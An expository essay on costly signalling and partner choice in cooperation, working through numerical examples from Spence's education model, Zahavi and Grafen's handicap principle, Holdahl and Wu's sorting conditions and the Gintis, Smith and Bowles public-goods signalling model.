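# Costly signalling and the choice of cooperative partners when types are hidden

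## Why do cooperators need a way to recognise each other?

Costly signalling is the use of an act that takes considerable effort or resources to show others something about oneself that they cannot see directly. Biologists have applied the idea to the peacock's train, economists to education and anthropologists to public feasts. A more contested application is to cooperation between people who know little about one another. Some people will help a partner at a loss to themselves, while others take the help and give nothing back, and the two can look alike. Cooperators would do better if they could find each other, but cheats benefit from copying any sign that cooperators use to do so. Perhaps cheats would be deterred if the sign took enough effort or resources, and Gintis, Smith and Bowles built a well-known model on this idea in 2001.

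An agent is any human or animal whose behaviour a model describes. An agent's type is a hidden trait that matters to a partner, such as ability, patience or a preference. A prosocial preference leads an agent to benefit others in ways that lower its own material payoff. It is unclear how such preferences could last, since they leave the agents who hold them materially worse off.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

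The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents meet once. Each can cooperate, which costs the cooperator k and gives the partner b, or defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. Because b is larger than k, two cooperators do better than two defectors. But whatever the partner does, an agent saves k by defecting. With b = 3 and k = 1, the agent choosing the row earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
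|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

The numbers are material payoffs (fitness), meaning resources or offspring, and they determine whether a type becomes more common. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out in his Tanner Lecture, *Evolution and the social contract* (2007), that a type can spread through imitation or social learning as well as genetic inheritance.

If a share x of a large population cooperates and pairs form at random, everyone meets a cooperator with probability x, so a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. Cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5 when half the population cooperates, and 1.7 and 2.7 when nine in ten do. The gap is always 1, which is the cost k. Defectors therefore multiply faster until no cooperators remain, even though the population's average payoff, 2x, falls as cooperation declines.

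In *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002), the economist Theodore Bergstrom proves what he calls the Iron Rule of Selfishness for groups of any size. If an agent's type does not affect whom it meets, and a prisoner's dilemma determines reproduction rates, the only stable population consists entirely of defectors. Skyrms concludes that any account of how cooperation evolved must use either an interaction that is not really a prisoner's dilemma or pairings that are not random.

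One objection is that real partners usually meet more than once. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Bergstrom cites, holds that the game of life is better modelled as an indefinitely repeated one, in which agents can reward and punish. Repetition does help, by changing the game. Skyrms gives an example in which each round has a six-in-ten chance of being followed by another. Some agents always defect, while others play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Over the whole relationship, two tit-for-tat players earn 7.5 each and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 7 and the tit-for-tat player earns 4. Cooperation can now persist, but only if more than two thirds of the population already plays tit for tat; from an even split, everyone ends up defecting. Repetition also does little to help someone who is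 dealing once with a stranger, or deciding which stranger to begin a long relationship with.

### How much assortment is enough

The other way out is for like to meet like more often than chance would produce, which economists call assortative matching. How much of it cooperators need is easy to work out. Say that a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability p, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability q. The cooperator then earns pb − k on average and the defector earns qb. The cooperator comes out ahead when (p − q)b > k. The difference p − q is the index of assortativity, r, so the condition is

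rb > k.

Under random matching, p and q are equal, so r is zero and the condition rb > k fails for any positive cost k. If the two types never mix, r is 1 and the condition becomes b > k. With b = 3 and k = 1, cooperators need r above one third.

We can picture r as the share of agents who always meet their own type, while the rest meet agents at random. If half the population are cooperators and r = 0.5, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 0.75 and earns 1.25 on average, while a defector meets a cooperator with probability 0.25 and earns 0.75. At r = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the payoffs are 0.8 and 1.2, so cooperators again earn less than defectors.

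Hamilton's rule, the core of the theory of kin selection, states that an animal will give up k of its own offspring to add b to a relative's when rb > k, where r is how closely the two are related. Bergstrom shows that this is a special case of the assortment condition, and *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on the same index, sets out the connection in detail. Siblings who each copy one parent's behaviour copy the same parent half the time, so r is one half. For half siblings r is a quarter, and for first cousins an eighth. With b = 3 and k = 1, the rule therefore favours cooperation between full siblings but not between half siblings.

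The condition does not depend on what cooperators know or want. Siblings can benefit under it without recognising who cooperates, because growing up in the same house already groups them together. Knowing who cooperates starts to matter when partners are strangers.

### Preferences that nobody can see

So far each agent has had a fixed behaviour. People, however, choose what to do based on what they want and what they expect from the other person. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to model this, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Wang and Wu (2026) describe it in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* as a process in which preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. Güth and Peleg set out the two steps of the analysis, which are to solve the game for agents with given preferences and then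 to put that solution into the material payoffs to see who gains.

The payoffs that guide an agent's choices can differ from its material or reproductive payoffs. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt add a term for conscience to an agent's utility. This term influences what the agent does but does not count towards its resources or offspring.

A conscience can benefit its owner when others can observe it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates two effects of an observable preference. The direct effect is that the agent stops maximising its own payoff, which lowers that payoff. The indirect effect is that partners react to the preference, which can raise the agent's payoff by more than the direct effect lowers it.

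A conditional cooperator is an agent who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Suppose it feels guilt worth 2 when it cheats a cooperator. Cheating then gives it a utility of 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating gives it 2, so it prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, it gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating, so it defects. If types are visible, two conditional cooperators can recognise each other, cooperate and earn 2 each, though they could also get stuck in mutual defection, because each wants to cooperate only if the other does. When a conditional cooperator meets a selfish agent, both defect and earn nothing, as do two selfish agents. So even under random matching, conditional cooperators who manage to cooperate with one another earn more on average than selfish agents, however few they are.

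When types are hidden, each agent knows only its own preference and the overall mix in the population, which game theorists call incomplete information. A conditional cooperator then has to treat every partner alike. If it expects a share q of partners to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3q − 1 to it and defecting is worth q, so it cooperates only when q is above one half. When conditional cooperators make up more than half the population, they cooperate with everyone and earn exactly 1 less than the selfish do, so their share falls. Once it drops below one half, they defect too and everyone earns zero. The preference may persist in the population, but it can't be seen in anyone's behaviour.

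Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, studied the evolution of preferences in a game of trust, where one agent moves before the other. In Wang and Wu's general statement of the result, conditional cooperators cannot survive when matching is random and types are unobservable, because they cannot adjust their behaviour to each partner.

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, let some agents detect types in exchange for some of their payoff. In their game, the first mover chooses whether to trust the second mover. If trusted, the second mover can reward that trust or exploit it. For example, each player might get 0.4 without trust and 0.8 if the second mover rewards it, while exploitation would give the first mover 0 and the second 1. A trustworthy second mover has a conscience strong enough to make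 it reward trust.

First movers who cannot tell the types apart will trust everyone as long as more than half of second movers are trustworthy. Trustworthy second movers then earn 0.8 and exploiters earn 1, so the trustworthy share falls. Once it is below one half, nobody trusts, the two types earn the same, and the decline stops. The exception is that first movers occasionally trust by mistake, which again rewards exploiters and reduces the trustworthy share further.

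First movers who can see types trust only trustworthy agents, so exploiters lose partners. While trustworthy agents are in the majority, they out-earn exploiters if more than a third of the population can see types. When they are in the minority, any number of informed agents is enough. If seeing types lowers an agent's payoff by 0.05, it is worthwhile only while the trustworthy share is between one quarter and three quarters, because checking is wasted when almost everyone is trustworthy or almost nobody is. As a result, the population never settles. It circles around a point where a third of agents are informed and three quarters are trustworthy. As trustworthy agents spread, fewer agents check, so exploiters return and checking becomes worthwhile again.

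The circling depends on agents being born with or without the skill of detection, as Güth and colleagues acknowledge. In earlier work, where agents decided whether to buy the information, a stable mixture could emerge. Neither version produces a wholly trustworthy population. Berninghaus and colleagues explain why in a variant where agents also choose whether to have a conscience. If everyone were trustworthy, nobody would pay to check, and agents would then do better by exploiting others. In the only equilibrium where all agents make the same choice, no one is trustworthy and no one checks.

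### Where assortment can come from

A fixed rule can bring cooperators together without anyone's knowledge or consent. Kinship is the clearest case, and place works in much the same way. Bergstrom describes a model in which farmers live around a lake and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with the neighbours on either side. Their sons imitate the most successful farmer they can see. Cooperation persists as long as cooperators live in clusters of at least three and defectors in clusters of at least two. Much of the theory of preference evolution also takes the degree of assortment as given, including Alger and Weibull's (2013) work on which moral preferences a given degree supports. But such rules do not help two unrelated people from different towns.

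Cooperators can also find each other through visible marks. Bergstrom considers agents who carry a label, "cooperator" or "defector", that is right more often than wrong. Everyone prefers a partner labelled "cooperator", so people end up with partners who share their own label. If the labels are right nine times in ten and half the population are cooperators, a true cooperator meets another cooperator 82 per cent of the time, while a true defector meets one 18 per cent of the time. The difference, r, is 0.64, far above the one third needed to favour cooperation when b = 3 and k = 1.

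This r depends on the mix. When almost everyone is a cooperator, most people labelled defectors are mislabelled cooperators, so a defector among them still finds good partners and r shrinks towards zero. When cooperators are very rare, most people labelled cooperators are mislabelled defectors, and r shrinks again. With these numbers, the population settles at about 92 per cent cooperators if it starts with more than about 8 per cent, and cooperators die out if it starts with fewer. Imperfect labels can therefore sustain cooperation, but they cannot start it when cooperators are too rare. Frank (1987), using a different model of partly informative signs, also found a lasting mixture of the two types.

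Assortment also arises when agents choose their own partners, which economists call endogenous matching. The labels above worked this way, since agents used them to decide whom to pair with. Bergstrom notes that if types were visible and groups could refuse entry, cooperators would admit only each other and the two types would live apart. Choice can work without labels too, because people go back to partners who treated them well. Skyrms reports that in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, even very simple learners sort themselves this way if they can change partners easily enough. Sorting is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, because defectors there want cooperative partners as well. Free choice of partners can also reduce some kinds of cooperation. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*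 (Barclay, 2025) presents a model in which agents who can easily replace a partner have less of a stake in that partner's welfare. They give more help where others can see it and less where nobody can.

### The problem of copying

Among strangers, marks and partner choice both depend on information about the partner, which defectors can gain by falsifying. *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, a 2020 paper, raises this as a weakness of the indirect evolutionary approach. Many of the approach's results assume that preferences are at least partly observable. These results are therefore vulnerable to mimics who display a preference for cooperation, then defect on the cooperators who believe them, gaining the benefit of the preference without its cost.

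Skyrms explains an idea from the economist Arthur Robson, in which a few newcomers to a population of defectors adopt a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with whoever sends it and defect against everyone else. They would do as well against the natives as the natives do against each other, and better among themselves, so they could spread. In a stag hunt, the signal can later fall out of use and cooperation will survive, since nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors do gain, and the first one to learn the signal earns 3 from every cooperator it meets. If defectors lose nothing by sending the signal, others will learn it too, until it no longer distinguishes cooperators from defectors. A hidden type is therefore credible only if there is some act that cooperators are willing to perform and that defectors, knowing exactly what they would gain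 by copying it, still prefer to avoid.

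## How can a costly signal sort agents by type, and why is the prisoner's dilemma the hard case?

An act that cooperators will perform and defectors will avoid is one kind of costly signal. Economists and biologists worked out the logic of such signals separately in the 1970s. The economists began with employers who cannot tell good workers from poor ones, and the biologists with females who cannot tell strong males from weak ones. In both cases the hidden trait is an ability. The same logic applies when the hidden trait is a willingness to cooperate, but its conditions are then much harder to meet.

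### Education as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, describes an employer who learns how productive a worker is only some time after hiring, and so has to choose among applicants by their visible traits. Spence calls traits that applicants can't control, such as sex, indices. He calls traits that they can change at a cost, such as education, signals. The cost includes time and effort as well as money. His applicants look for work too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty, and he argues that the cost of the signal serves the same purpose as reputation does for people who are in a market all the time. Two strangers about to play a single prisoner's dilemma similarly have no reputation to go on.

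In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Education does not raise productivity. The employer believes that workers with at least y* units are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Because a worker's wage depends only on whether they reach y*, every worker chooses either y* units or none.

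Less productive workers get 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so they skip it whenever y* is above 1. Productive workers also get 1 without education, but 2 − y*/2 with it, so they get it whenever y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers. At y* = 1.5, for example, education would leave less productive workers with 0.5 and productive workers with 1.25. The employer's expectation that educated workers are worth 2 proves correct, and nobody has a reason to change. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which different types act differently, so the signal reveals the type.

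In the example, the threshold could lie anywhere between 1 and 2. Spence points out that men and women with identical abilities could settle at different thresholds, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, if the employer judges each sex by its own record. Productive women would then have to study more than productive men to prove their productivity.

The market may also fail to sort workers at all. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike and the signal reveals nothing. Suppose that half the workers are of each type, and the employer pays uneducated workers the average of 1.5 because it has no reason to think they are less productive than average. If the better wage of 2 requires more than one unit of education, neither type finds the education worthwhile. There is also a pooling equilibrium in which everyone studies. If the employer pays 1 to people without the required education and 1.5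 to people with it, both types will meet a requirement of up to half a unit, and the employer still can't tell them apart even though everyone has sent the costly signal.

Spence's workers can be sorted by type because education costs the productive ones less. If it cost both kinds the same, they would make the same choice. A difference in cost is not always enough, however. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would be too little to set the productive workers apart, and three would cost them more than they would gain from the higher wage.

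The difference in cost also has to follow the trait being signalled. Spence notes that a signal's cost can fall with one kind of ability but not another, so the same characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and useless for others. This matters for cooperation because someone who finds exams easy may be a productive worker, but it's hard to see why that person should also be generous.

### The peacock's handicap

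Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, arrived at a similar idea from a puzzle of Darwin's. Females of many species prefer males with features that seem to hinder survival. A peacock's plumes make him easier for predators to see and probably slow his escape. Zahavi argues that females prefer the plumes because of these dangers. A male who survives with them has passed a test. An equally good male with a short tail would be even safer, but females could not pick him out.

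Zahavi reads several other habits in the same way. Kittiwakes, which are cliff-nesting seabirds, fight fiercely for sites in the middle of the colony while well-protected sites elsewhere stand empty. The birds in the middle breed more successfully, so a female who pairs with a male there gets a good mate. He said that such cases illustrate the principle but do not prove it.

According to *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022), biologists were sceptical of the idea at first and widely accepted it only after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave it a formal model. Grafen distinguishes several things Zahavi might have meant. On a literal reading of the test, males carry the handicap whatever their quality, the weak ones die more often, and females choose among the survivors. Grafen thinks such models don't describe signalling at all. In his own version, each male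 adjusts the size of the handicap to his own quality. A weak male could grow a long tail, but he would not benefit from it. This is the version that bears on cooperation, because defectors can normally copy what cooperators do.

In Grafen's model, a male's fitness depends on how much he advertises (a), what quality females believe he has (p) and what quality he really has (q). The change in his fitness when he advertises slightly more is w₁, and the change when females rate him slightly higher is w₂. Grafen assumes that w₁ is negative, that w₂ is positive and, most importantly, that the ratio w₁/w₂ rises with q. Because the ratio is negative, it gets closer to zero as it rises, so a better male loses less fitness from advertising relative to what he gains from a higher rating. This can happen because advertising harms better males less or because they benefit more from a high rating.

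In one of his examples, a male survives with probability q raised to the power a, and his fitness is that probability times his number of mates. Suppose that raising a from 1 to 2 increases any male's number of mates from 1 to 1.5. For a male with q = 0.8, survival falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but fitness rises from 0.8 to 0.96. For a male with q = 0.4, survival falls from 0.4 to 0.16, and fitness falls from 0.4 to 0.24. Both males gain the same number of mates, but only the better male increases his fitness by advertising more.

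Grafen also proves a result in the other direction. If a stable signalling system exists in which better males advertise more and males always benefit from a higher rating, then the signals must be honest and costly, and they must be costlier for worse males relative to the benefit. His informal argument is that females would stop attending to a signal that misled them, so a signal that lasts must be honest on average. Weak males would like to pass for strong ones, so if they don't, exaggerating must cost them more than it brings. Strong males do advertise more, so advertising must cost them less relative to the benefit.

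Biologists still argue about how much of this needs the term "handicap". *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) explains honest signals by trade-offs instead. Both sides can agree that honest signalling requires the sender's situation to differ by type.

### Two inequalities

The economists Holdahl and Wu (2021), in *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms*, bring this logic to the choice of partners. Their agents are of a high or a low type, H or L, and pair up to mate or to look for food. Types are hidden. V(H,L) is the payoff of a high type whose partner is a low type, and so on. In their numerical example the payoffs, which are reproduction rates, are:

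| | Partner is high | Partner is low |
|---|---|---|
| High type | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Low type | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Agents who pay K for a signal pair with other agents who have paid, and everyone else pairs with the rest. For the signal to sort them, high types must gain by paying:

V(H,H) − K > V(H,L), or 1.15 − K > 0.90, which means that K is below 0.25.

Low types must lose by paying:

V(L,L) > V(L,H) − K, or 0.80 > 0.85 − K, which means that K is above 0.05.

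The incentive condition is that the signal must be worth its cost to the intended type and not to the others, judged by each type's own preferences. Any K between 0.05 and 0.25 meets this condition here. Below 0.05, low types would also send the signal, and above 0.25, even high types would not. At K = 0.1, which Holdahl and Wu use in their simulations, high types earn 1.05 and low types earn 0.80. The result doesn't depend on how many agents of each type there are, so high types send the signal even when low types have nearly disappeared.

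Adding the two inequalities makes K drop out:

V(H,H) + V(L,L) > V(H,L) + V(L,H).

The inequality holds with these numbers, since 1.95 is greater than 1.75. If it failed, no price would separate the types, because any price high enough to keep low types out would also keep high types out. This is a form of the single-crossing condition, which requires that the type to be recognised gain more from a good partner, or pay less for the signal, than the type to be excluded. Here a high type gains 0.25 by swapping a low partner for a high one, while a low type gains only 0.05. The name comes from the fact that if we graph, for each type, the reward that would just make up for each level of the signal, the curves of two types cross only once.

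Spence's workers meet the condition through a difference in cost. The higher wage is a gain of 1 for both kinds of worker, but education costs the productive ones half as much. In Grafen's model, a difference in either cost or benefit is enough.

### Cooperators and defectors

In a social dilemma, the hidden type is whether an agent cooperates. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. Suppose for now that cooperators always cooperate, defectors always defect, and sending the signal costs either type K.

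A cooperator who finds a cooperative partner instead of a defecting one gains R − S. A defector who does so gains T − P. The signal sorts them only if K lies between these two numbers with the cooperator's gain on top, so

R + P > T + S.

The first three rows of this table are standard games with payoffs from *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026). The last row is the b and k game with b = 3 and k = 1.

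| Game | R | S | T | P | Cooperator's gain, R − S | Defector's gain, T − P | Prices that sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | none |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | none |
| b and k game | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | none |

A costly signal easily separates the types in the stag hunt. A defector gains from a cooperative partner, but much less than another cooperator would, so a signal that costs 3 attracts cooperators and deters defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains more from a cooperative partner than a cooperator does. Deterring defectors takes a cost above 4, but no cooperator would accept a cost above 3. Signalling fails by a wider margin in the snowdrift game, where a lone cooperator still does better than two defectors do, because a cooperator loses so little when paired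 with a defector.

Signalling may still work in some settings where people play a prisoner's dilemma. Holdahl and Wu stress that their H and L are types, not strategies, and they describe a foraging game in which hard work is never worthwhile for the individual, so everyone is lazy whatever their type. High types still find more food than low types, and if partners divide the food according to productivity, the payoffs can have the same ranking as in their example. A signal could then sort foragers by skill, but it couldn't help anyone find a hard-working partner because all of them are lazy.

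### The game with benefit b and cost k

The b and k game is a borderline case. Here R = b − k, S = −k, T = b and P = 0. A cooperator's gain from a cooperative partner is

R − S = (b − k) − (−k) = b,

and a defector's gain is T − P = b. The cost of cooperating cancels out, because a cooperator pays k whoever the partner is. A good partner is worth exactly the same to both types, just as in Spence's market, but nothing here makes the signal cheaper for the type that ought to send it. Defectors stay away only if K is at least b. A cooperator who pays b for the signal and then meets another cooperator ends up with

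b − k − K ≤ b − k − b = −k.

With b = 3 and k = 1, a cooperator who signals earns at most −1, the same as it would earn by cooperating with a defector without signalling. Defectors paired with each other earn 0.

Conditional cooperators do not escape this problem. A conditional cooperator would defect against a defector, so its worst expected payoff is 0 instead of −k. A cooperative partner is therefore worth only b − k to it, or 2 in the example, but 3 to a selfish agent. Because the conditional cooperator can protect itself against bad partners, it has less reason than a defector to send a costly signal to get a good one.

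### Coming out ahead

Getting the incentives right does not necessarily ensure that the intended type survives. Types spread according to material payoff, so the intended type's material payoff, minus the cost of the signal, must also be at least as high as its rivals'.

In Holdahl and Wu's example, high types who signal do better than low types as a direct result of the payoffs. High types earn more than low types with any given partner, and would eventually take over the population even without a signal. A high type who signals earns more than it would with a low partner, which is already more than a low type earns. Similarly, Grafen's better males put more into advertising and still end up with higher fitness.

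In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator always earns less than a defector would with the same partner, so sending the signal can be a cooperator's best choice and still leave it worse off than agents who don't send it. Even the stag hunt shows some of this. Cooperators there will accept a signal cost K of up to 5 to avoid defectors, but defectors earn 1 among themselves, so cooperators keep up only if K is at most 4. When K is 4.5, the signal sorts the two types perfectly, but the cooperators die out.

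The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case because a signal that sorts the types can leave cooperators with less than defectors. Suppose that two cooperators in the b and k game each get a bonus of 0.5 because they work well together. A cooperator's gain from a good partner is now 3.5 and a defector's is still 3, so a signal that costs 3.2 sorts them. But the cooperators earn 2.5 − 3.2 = −0.7 and the defectors earn 0. Cooperators who enjoy cooperating enough would send the signal even without the bonus and feel that they had done well, but their material payoff would be −1.2.

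In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no signal that costs everyone the same amount K can deter defectors from signalling and still leave signallers earning at least as much as defectors. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Deterring defectors requires K to be at least T − P, while signallers earn at least as much as defectors only if K is at most R − P. Both conditions can hold only if R is at least as large as T. Since T exceeds R in every prisoner's dilemma, no value of K works, whatever the cooperators feel about it.

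### What equally priced signals can still do

The argument concerns stable states in which a signal reliably marks one type. Cooperation might still survive in a population that never reaches a stable state, and Abolhasani and colleagues used a simulation to look for it. Their 1,800 agents could send any of 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5 that was the same for every agent. Each agent also had a rule for whether to cooperate in response to each signal. Agents met at random for a single game, the successful ones left more offspring, and signals and rules occasionally mutated.

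All of these signals cost far too little to keep a defector out of any of the games in the table. Cooperation still became almost universal in the stag hunt, where signals mostly helped agents settle on an outcome that suited everyone, and low-cost signals came to dominate. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stayed well above zero but remained less common than defection. The most common pairing was one cooperating agent and one defecting agent, and mutual cooperation was fairly rare.

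Cooperation persists because new signals keep replacing old ones. A new signal draws cooperation while few agents use it, but as it spreads, exploiters adopt it and agents stop responding to it. By then another signal may have taken its place. This resembles the private signal in Robson's story, except that the process starts again each time a signal fails. When Abolhasani and colleagues replaced the simulation with equations for average behaviour, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed. With their payoffs, defecting earns 1 + x more than cooperating, where x is the average rate of cooperation, so defecting earns more at every x. They could restore partial cooperation only by adding a bonus for rare signals, which they present as a simplified stand-in for what happens in the simulation.

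The simulation is good evidence that a signal can be costly, common and useful to its sender without revealing the sender's type. It is weaker evidence for the survival of cooperators, because an agent that cooperates with senders of one signal may defect against senders of another, and much of the cooperation goes to agents that don't return it. Mutual cooperation increased when agents were placed on a grid, where they played with their neighbours and were replaced by neighbours' offspring, but much of the increase seems to come from ordinary clustering.

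### Three ways out

One way out is for the signal to cost the two types different amounts. Let K_C be what a cooperator pays and K_D what a defector pays. In the b and k game, deterring defectors takes K_D ≥ b. Cooperators come out ahead only if b − k − K_C is above 0, so K_C has to be below b − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

K_D − K_C > k.

The signal's cost to defectors therefore has to exceed its cost to cooperators by more than the cost of cooperating. With b = 3 and k = 1, a signal that costs cooperators 1.5 and defectors 3.2 works, and cooperators earn 0.5 while defectors earn nothing. A large enough gap is necessary but not sufficient. If the signal cost cooperators 1 and defectors 2.5, the gap would be 1.5, but defectors would still send it. In other prisoner's dilemmas the gap has to exceed T − R, which is 2 in the game from the table.

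It is unclear why cooperators should find any signal that much easier to send. Spence and Grafen could appeal to ability, since a bright student studies with less effort and a strong bird carries a long tail more easily. Holdahl and Wu mention two models based on a similar difference in character. In Hopkins's (2014) model, altruists signal by helping others, and in one by Przepiorka and Diekmann (2021), patient people send a signal that impatient people find too costly. Altruists may mind the sacrifice of helping less than others do, but that alone satisfies only the incentive condition, because they may give up just as much in material terms.

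Grafen allows for cheats, males whose advertising costs are unusually low for their quality, and thinks a signalling system can tolerate them if they are few enough for the signal to stay honest on average. Defectors who could send the signal at the same cost as cooperators would be a more serious problem. They would earn k more than cooperators with the same partners and, if they passed on both their low costs and their tendency to defect, would become more common until the signal was worthless. The low cost has to be tied to cooperating itself, or at least to something that defectors can't easily acquire.

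A signal can also sort agents if cooperation is worth more when both partners cooperate, which economists call complementary payoffs. If the bonus for mutual cooperation in the b and k game is 2 instead of 0.5, two cooperators get 4 each, and a defector still gets 3 from a cooperator. A signal cost between 3 and 4 then meets both conditions, even if it is the same for everyone. But the game is now a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a cooperator no longer earns more than cooperating. The complementarity can also come from agents' preferences. Wang and Wu's parochial agents, who get utility only from partners of their own type, will sort themselves even when types are hidden.

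Repeated interaction changes the game in a similar direction. With the payoffs from Skyrms's example, having a tit-for-tat partner instead of a defector is worth 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 to a tit-for-tat player and 7 − 5 = 2 to a defector. A signal that costs between 2 and 2.5 would separate the two types and leave the tit-for-tat players at least as well off as under mutual defection.

Cooperation can also be the signal instead of the hidden type. In that case, the ordinary logic of ability signalling still applies. Zahavi gave the example of the black-and-white plumage of many adult seabirds, which draws other birds to any food its owner finds. Young birds, even two-year-olds, are dull-coloured. He suggested that adults able to share their food in this way are advertising their quality, and that they gain a better mate in return. Such a bird has to be strong, but it doesn't have to care about the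 birds that eat with it.

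## What did Gintis, Smith and Bowles show in 2001?

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, modelled human groups in which helping benefits the helper much as it does among Zahavi's birds. They argue that helping a whole group can be an honest sign of a person's quality as a mate, ally or competitor, and that the better alliances helpers gain make up for what they give. Zahavi and others had made this argument in words, but nobody had modelled it formally.

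In an earlier draft of *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Smith, Bowles and Gintis (2000) note that the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of East Africa share some kinds of food with everyone in the community, whatever each person has contributed before. Some hunters regularly bring in more than others and take the same share, yet they end up with higher status and more offspring. Tit for tat doesn't easily explain this sharing, because a hunter who stops sharing in response to one idle neighbour also punishes everyone else, possibly dozens of people.

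### The model

A group has n members, between 10 and 100, which is about the size of a foraging band. Once in each period, every member can provide a benefit worth g to each of the others. Providing it costs the member c, and the provider gets no share of the benefit. The benefit is a public good in the sense that the others' total gain, g(n − 1), is larger than c. Members meet for one period and don't sort themselves into groups. With nothing else in the model, nobody would provide the benefit, because each member would save c by not doing so.

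Gintis and colleagues add hidden differences in quality and a choice of allies. Members are of high or low quality, and providing the benefit costs a low-quality member c′, which is more than c. Members know their own quality but not anyone else's, although everyone knows the share p of the group that is of high quality. Each member also acts as a partner, who can choose an ally from the group, such as a mate or a political supporter. A partner gains h from a high-quality ally, a smaller amount l from a low-quality one, and nothing without an ally. A member gains s from each partner who chooses it, and many partners can choose the same member. A partner must bear a small monitoring cost, ν, to learn which members provided the benefit.

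Helping is itself the signal here, so c combines the cost of giving (k earlier) with the cost of signalling (K earlier). For example, in a group of 20 with g = 0.5, c = 2, c′ = 5, s = 1, h = 3, l = 1 and ν = 0.1, one provider gives the others 9.5 in total and loses 2.

A signaller can always signal, signal only if it is of high quality, signal only if it is of low quality, or never signal. A partner can choose anyone, choose only among those who signal, choose only among those who don't, or choose nobody. The table gives the payoffs when three in ten members are of high quality. A signaller's payoff is the average over its chances of being high or low quality, assuming all the others signal honestly and partners choose among those who signal. A partner's payoff is for a group of honest signallers. Both payoffs leave out the benefits that others provide, which everyone receives whatever they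 do.

| Signaller's strategy | Payoff | Partner's strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only if high quality | 0.40 | Choose among those who signal | 2.9 |
| Never signal | 0 | Choose anyone | 1.6 |
| Always signal | −0.77 | Choose among those who don't signal | 0.9 |
| Signal only if low quality | −1.17 | Choose nobody | 0 |

The two strategies in the first row are best replies to each other. Gintis and colleagues call this combination the honest signalling equilibrium. It is a separating equilibrium because only high-quality members provide the public good.

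Watching for signals has to be worth the trouble. A partner who picks at random gets ph + (1 − p)l on average. A partner who watches gets h, less ν, as long as at least one member signals, which is almost certain in a group of any size. With p = 0.3 and 20 members, its probability is 0.999. Watching therefore pays when

(h − l)(1 − p) > ν.

In the example the left side is 1.4, above the threshold of 0.1. If 96 per cent of the group were of high quality, the left side would be 0.08, below the threshold, and partners would do better to pick at random. Checking also stopped being worthwhile in the trust game of Güth and colleagues when almost everyone was trustworthy.

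### When only high-quality members signal

In the honest equilibrium there are n partners and pn signallers, so each signaller gets 1/p allies on average and earns s/p from them. A high-quality member signals if this is more than c, and a low-quality member stays out if it is less than c′. Both hold when

pc′ > s > pc,

or, in terms of the share of high-quality members,

s/c′ < p < s/c.

With s = 1, c = 2 and c′ = 5, signalling is honest when p lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The next table shows how honest signalling fails below and above this range.

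| Share of high quality, p | Return from signalling, s/p | High-quality member's net gain | Low-quality member's net gain from faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.33 | −1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | −0.33 | −3.33 |

At p = 0.1, signallers are rare and each has ten allies, so a low-quality member would gain by signalling too, even at a cost of 5. At p = 0.6, a signaller has fewer than two allies, and the benefit from them does not cover even the lower cost that high-quality members face, so they stop signalling.

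The share of each type matters in the 2001 model because signallers compete for a fixed number of partners. It made no difference in Holdahl and Wu's model, where a signaller paired with one other signaller. Gintis and colleagues note that Grafen's model and most later ones lacked this dependence on frequency.

Theorem 1 in the paper states when any such range exists. When being chosen as an ally is beneficial (s > 0) and partners prefer high-quality allies (h > l), some values of p support honest signalling if and only if c′ is larger than both c and s. If signalling had the same cost for both types, the lower and upper limits on p would coincide. Because p cannot exceed 1, a signaller has at least one ally on average and so gains at least s. If c′ were below s, low-quality members would therefore always benefit from faking the signal.

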